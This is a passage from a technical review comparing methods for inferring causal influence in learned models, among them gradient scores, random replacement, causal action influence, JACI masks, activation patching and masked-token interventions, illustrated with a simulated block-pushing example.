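$$H^{\ell}_{j,i} = E\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(X_{i,t} \mid X_{<t})}{\partial x_{j,t-\ell}}\right)^{2}\right].$$

They prove that variable *j* directly causes variable *i* after a delay of $\ell$ steps if and only if this number is above zero. The proof assumes that every cause comes earlier than its effect and falls within the recorded history, that hidden variables create no false dependences, and that effects do not cancel exactly. Because the formula uses the whole distribution, it can also detect an input that changes only how uncertain the outcome is.

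The average runs over all states, so the result is one graph for all of them, not a local one. Because an estimate of *H* is never exactly zero, Wang and colleagues keep either the *k* highest-scoring inputs for each outcome or every input with more than an equal share of the total. The two rules gave similar results on small problems, but the equal-share rule tended to do worse as the recorded history grew longer. The top-*k* rule requires someone to choose the number of causes in advance.

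### Replacing an input with random values

Larger changes can reveal what a gradient misses. Chuck and colleagues replace one input with random values, leave the others alone, and average the change in the outcome:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \left\lVert f\big(s_i \leftarrow v_m\big) - y \right\rVert_1 > \tau .$$

Here *f* is the trained network and $v_1, \dots, v_M$ are the random values. One printed version of the formula omits the subtraction of *y*, but the appendix describes the comparison with it included. With five inputs and 100 values for each, the test takes 500 runs of the network for every state.

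Suppose *f* is a perfect model of the line and the random positions lie between 0 and 100. If we ignore positions where objects would overlap, replacing the block's position changes the outcome by an average of 25, replacing the pusher's by about 2, and replacing the obstacle's by 0.02. Any threshold between 0.02 and 2 gives the right answer for these three. The obstacle scores low because only about two positions in a hundred would have stopped the block.

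This depends on collisions being rare. In most of the artificial tasks that Chuck and colleagues used, each influence was active in roughly half the states, so a random value often switched on an influence that had been off. Even a perfect model would then sometimes give a high score to an input that had done nothing in that state, which is the same mistake as blaming the distant obstacle.

Chuck and colleagues mainly blame the network, which was trained on observed values. They think it overfitted and handled the random values badly. They also found that a suitable threshold could vary between training runs.

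### Mutual information between action and next state

The score that Seitzer and colleagues proposed, causal action influence, varies only the action. It compares the predicted distribution of an object's next state under each action with the average distribution over all actions:

$$C^j(s) = I(S'_j ; A \mid S = s) = E_{a \sim \pi}\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big( P(S'_j \mid s, a) \,\big\Vert\, P(S'_j \mid s) \big) \right].$$

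$S'_j$ is the next state of object *j*, *A* is the action, and π is the agent's rule for picking actions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution is from another.

Armengol Urpí and colleagues compute the influence score with a network that predicts a mean and a variance for the next state. They run the network on a sample of actions and average the predicted distributions to get $P(S'_j \mid s)$. Suppose only one of three equally likely actions pushes the block, moving it one unit. If the network predicts the block's position with a standard deviation of 0.1, the score is 0.64. If the pusher can't reach the block, the score is 0.

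Armengol Urpí and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on choosing the threshold well. Probably no single threshold works everywhere, because the score depends on both the size of the effect and the network's uncertainty. If the push in the example moved the block by only 0.05, the score would be about 0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.1, but about 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.01.

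In the robot-arm test, the score was more stable across training runs than attention was. But it measures only the influence of the action, so it cannot be used to test for a link between the obstacle and the block.

### JACI and learned masks

Chuck and colleagues designed JACI (Joint Optimization for Actual Cause Inference) to learn which inputs a prediction can do without. One network, *h*, reads the whole state and gives every input a 1 or a 0. This list is the mask. A second network, *f*, receives only the inputs marked 1 and predicts the outcome. Training looks for the parameters θ of *h* and φ of *f* that minimize

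$$\sum_{n} \Big( \lvert h(s^{(n)};\theta)\rvert + \beta\, \big\lVert f(s^{(n)}, b^{(n)};\phi) - y^{(n)} \big\rVert \Big), \qquad b^{(n)} = h(s^{(n)};\theta),$$

where $\lvert h\rvert$ is the number of inputs kept and β sets the price of a prediction error.

When a free push moves the block by one unit, a mask that keeps only the block leads *f* to predict that the block stays put. The loss is then 1 for the mask plus β for the error. A mask that keeps the action, the pusher and the block allows a perfect prediction, with a loss of 3. This larger mask has the lower loss if β is greater than 2. For a push of 0.1 units, β would have to exceed 20. So β also sets a threshold for how much an input must improve the prediction to be kept in the mask.

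The objective directly covers two of the three conditions for a cause. It uses the length of the mask to measure minimality and the accuracy of prediction to measure invariance, because if *f* predicts correctly without the obstacle, the obstacle's position makes no difference among the states with that mask. JACI doesn't change the selected inputs to test the third condition, necessity. Chuck and colleagues only encourage necessity through the design of *h*, which applies the same small network to each input together with a summary of the scene.

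Training alternates between the two networks, one step each. A mask of exact zeros and ones would give *h* no gradient to learn from, so *h* outputs a probability for each input. The program keeps each input with that probability and multiplies the inputs it keeps by their probabilities. After training, an input counts as a cause if its probability exceeds 0.99.

The main difficulty is that *h* can get stuck keeping every input or none. If *f* has only been trained with an empty mask, it hasn't learned to use the pusher's position, so revealing the pusher brings no immediate improvement. If *f* has always received every input, hiding even an irrelevant one may make its prediction worse. Chuck and colleagues reduce this risk by starting *h* with a learning rate a tenth of *f*'s, so that each network can adjust to the other.

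They also vary β during training, because no fixed value worked reliably. They aim to mask less while predictions are poor. Their formula is $\beta = \hat\beta e^{-\text{error}}$, where the base value $\hat\beta$ is between 1 and 10 depending on the task. In the objective as printed, this would mask more while predictions are poor, because a large error would shrink the weight on accuracy. The formula makes sense if β multiplies the length of the mask instead, and the name "adaptive lasso rate" in their list of settings suggests that it does.

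The table shows the percentage of wrong answers for each method.

| Possible causes of the outcome | JACI | Gradient | Random replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input | 3.6 | 8.8 | 42 |
| Two inputs, each with its own condition | 2.6 | 27 | 42 |
| Three inputs, each with its own condition | 4.5 | 41 | 44 |
| Three inputs with a shared condition | 2.0 | 17 | 44 |
| Last variable in a chain of causes | 9.3 | 46 | 47 |
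| One input, with 20 numbers per variable | 7.7 | 8.0 | 45 |
| One input, active in under 10 per cent of states | 0.2 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| Pushing | 13 | 22 | 41 |
| Breakout | 3.6 | 10 | 35 |

JACI's errors ranged from 0.2 to 13 per cent, compared with 2.1 to 46 for gradients, 7.7 to 47 for random replacement and 9.9 to 50 for attention. It used a cut-off of 0.99 for every task, while the other methods used the best threshold for each task, chosen with the true answers. However, JACI needs careful tuning of β and the learning rates. If Chuck and colleagues chose those settings by looking at the errors, JACI benefited from the true answers too.

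JACI no longer has a clear lead over gradients when each variable has 20 numbers, because the difference is smaller than the variation between runs. JACI's results on the chain varied widely, with a standard deviation of 7.6 points. Chuck and colleagues could not explain why the chain was so hard.

Pushing has the highest error, which may be partly due to the objective. When an obstacle stops the block completely, the simulator lists action, pusher, block and obstacle as causes. But the block ends where it started, so *f* can predict the outcome from the block alone, and a mask with only the block gets a smaller penalty. The training data make this worse. Because contact is rare, Chuck and colleagues trained a separate model to predict the block's next position from its present one, then trained JACI more heavily on states where that model failed. Pushes that don't move the block don't get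 this extra training, because the model predicts them correctly.

JACI also takes a lot of computation, since each outcome needs its own pair of networks. It also cannot show what an existing Transformer relies on. If JACI omits the obstacle and the Transformer gives it a weight of 0.3, the Transformer may be using the obstacle needlessly, or it may not be using it at all despite the weight. Telling these cases apart requires changing the Transformer's own inputs or internal activity.

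### Activation patching

In activation patching, a researcher runs a trained network on two inputs, copies one component's activations from the second run into the first, and measures how far the first run's prediction moves toward the second's.

Suppose a Transformer predicts 52 for the block when the obstacle is at 20, and 50 when the obstacle is at 51. Copying one layer's attention output from the second run into the first changes the prediction from 52 to 51. The patch has recovered half the difference. If the prediction is a list of numbers $\ell$, the same fraction is

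$$R = \frac{\langle \ell_{\text{patch}} - \ell_{\text{base}},\ \ell_{\text{donor}} - \ell_{\text{base}} \rangle}{\langle \ell_{\text{donor}} - \ell_{\text{base}},\ \ell_{\text{donor}} - \ell_{\text{base}} \rangle},$$

where "base" is the first run, "donor" is the second, and the angle brackets stand for the dot product.

In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) used this measure on 45 Transformers, each with two layers and one attention head per layer. The training data consisted of groups of three symbols. One symbol stood for the value of a hidden switch, and the other two stood for effects that matched it with a probability of 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. The three symbols appeared in shuffled order, so a cause could come before or after its effects.

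In every network, one layer had sparse attention and the other had nearly flat attention. The sparse layer was the first in 31 networks and the second in 14. Mohammadpour and Franke patched each layer's attention output at the latest symbol. Patching the sparse layer recovered much of the difference between the two runs, and patching the flat layer recovered almost none. Patching both recovered no more than patching the sparse layer alone. The residual connection by itself recovered 0.469 of the difference, which leaves about 0.53 for the sparse layer if the two shares sum to 1.

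A head with evenly spread attention weights can still pass on all the information a prediction requires. The heads like this in these networks did not, but finding that out took an intervention because the weights alone could not show it.

Even in the layer that mattered, the weights revealed little about causes. They depended on a symbol's position in the group, not its identity. The second symbol therefore gave the first the same weight whether the first was its cause, its effect or another effect of the same switch. Mohammadpour and Franke use this setup to separate causality within the model from causality in the process that generated the data. They point out that earlier experiments, including those of Nichani and colleagues, did not distinguish the two. In those experiments, a symbol's position determined its cause, so attention that followed position was bound to match the true graph.

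They then tried a more demanding intervention. They found a direction in the network's internal activity that seemed to represent its estimate of the probability that the switch was on, and shifted the activity along it. If the network uses this estimate, its predictions for the switch and for an unseen effect should change together by the right amounts. If the effect matches the switch's state with probability 0.8, raising the probability that the switch is on from 80 to 94 per cent should raise that of the effect from 68 to 76 per cent. The predictions followed this relation closely. A component that just happened to change one output would be unlikely to pass this test.

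### States the network never trained on

All these interventions can put a network in a state that never occurred in training. Its output then reflects how it extrapolates, which may have little to do with how it normally works. In the pushing task, six objects of size 1 by 1 share a 5 by 5 area, so an obstacle moved to a random position often overlaps another object, which never happens in the training data. Chuck and colleagues mention the same problem in Breakout, where some combinations of positions are impossible.

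Patching can also put a network in a state that no input produces, even though it uses only activity from real runs. In the networks of Mohammadpour and Franke, a patched state combined the attention output for one symbol with a residual connection carrying another. Armengol Urpí and colleagues faced the same problem when they swapped objects between records. They could have recalculated the action's influence in the new state, as CoDA does with attention, but they chose not to because the network might be unreliable there. They accepted that a few of the new records would be physically impossible.

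Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, turn this objection into a condition they call validity. An intervention is valid if the model's training included the altered states or explicitly prepared the model for them. Their second condition, agreement, requires an explanation to predict an intervention's effect to within a stated tolerance.

Gradients can fail on agreement. In the free push, the derivative of the block's final position with respect to the pusher's position is 1, which implies that moving the pusher back from 49 to 40 would lower the block's final position by 9. It actually falls by 2, because the pusher no longer reaches the block. Random replacement is more likely to fail on validity.

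Madsen and colleagues built a language model, Steerling-8B, to meet the condition. During training a program hides random tokens behind a mask symbol, and the model learns to fill them in. To measure the effect of a token, one replaces it with the mask symbol and records the change in the score of the output:

$$\alpha_i = \ell_y(x) - \ell_y(x_{\setminus i}) .$$

Because the model was trained with missing tokens, the altered input resembles its training inputs. JACI's second network has a similar advantage for the masks it was trained with, as does SPARTAN with its closed gates. But the masks have to be part of training, so the method can't simply be applied to a finished model. Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B came within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. They were assessing their own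 model, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of masking on performance.

A valid mask can still give a misleading answer about causes, because hiding the obstacle is different from moving it out of the way. If a network has learned to predict without the obstacle's position, its predictions will reflect the chance of a collision, so on the line it would predict 51.98 instead of 52.

Redundant inputs are a more serious problem. Suppose again that a colored marker always sits on the pusher. A network trained with masks learns to infer the position of one from the other, so hiding only one makes no difference. Removing one input at a time would therefore suggest that neither matters, even though hiding both would change the prediction a great deal. Validity ensures that the network can handle the changed input, but the researcher must still choose what to change.

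### Checking the pusher, the block and the obstacle

Suppose a Transformer correctly predicts 52 for the free push, and its path matrix gives the obstacle a value of 0.3. The following check would show whether the obstacle influenced the prediction.

1. **Choose the set of states.** Keep the action, pusher and block as they are, and let the obstacle stand anywhere from 0 to 40 or from 60 to 100. Confirm that the training data include similar states, and measure the network's usual error on new examples of them. Say it is 0.05.
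2. **Move the obstacle within the set.** Try 20 positions or more. If the prediction stays within about 0.05 of 52, the obstacle has no influence here beyond the network's ordinary error, whatever its weight.
3. **Put it in the way.** With the obstacle at 51, the prediction should drop to 50. If it stays at 52, the network has not learned about collisions, and its indifference to the obstacle in step 2 is no evidence about the real scene.
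4. **Test the other inputs.** Moving the pusher back to 40 should also lower the prediction to 50. A large move is necessary for the block, because a small one leaves its final position unchanged. If two inputs always moved together in training, change both at once as well as one at a time.
5. **Locate the route, if it matters.** Take the run with the obstacle at 51 and patch each layer's attention output at the block's token into the original run. This can show which layer carries information about a collision.
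6. **Repeat the moves outside the network.** Make the same changes in the simulator, or with real objects, and compare the outcomes with the predictions. Steps 2 to 5 concern only influence in the model.

The tolerance of 0.05 in step 2 is also a threshold, but it is in the same units as the block's position and comes from an error that anyone can measure without knowing the true causes. A cut-off on attention weights has neither advantage. Repeating steps 2 to 4 with a few more newly trained networks would show whether the answer reflects the scene or only one particular network.
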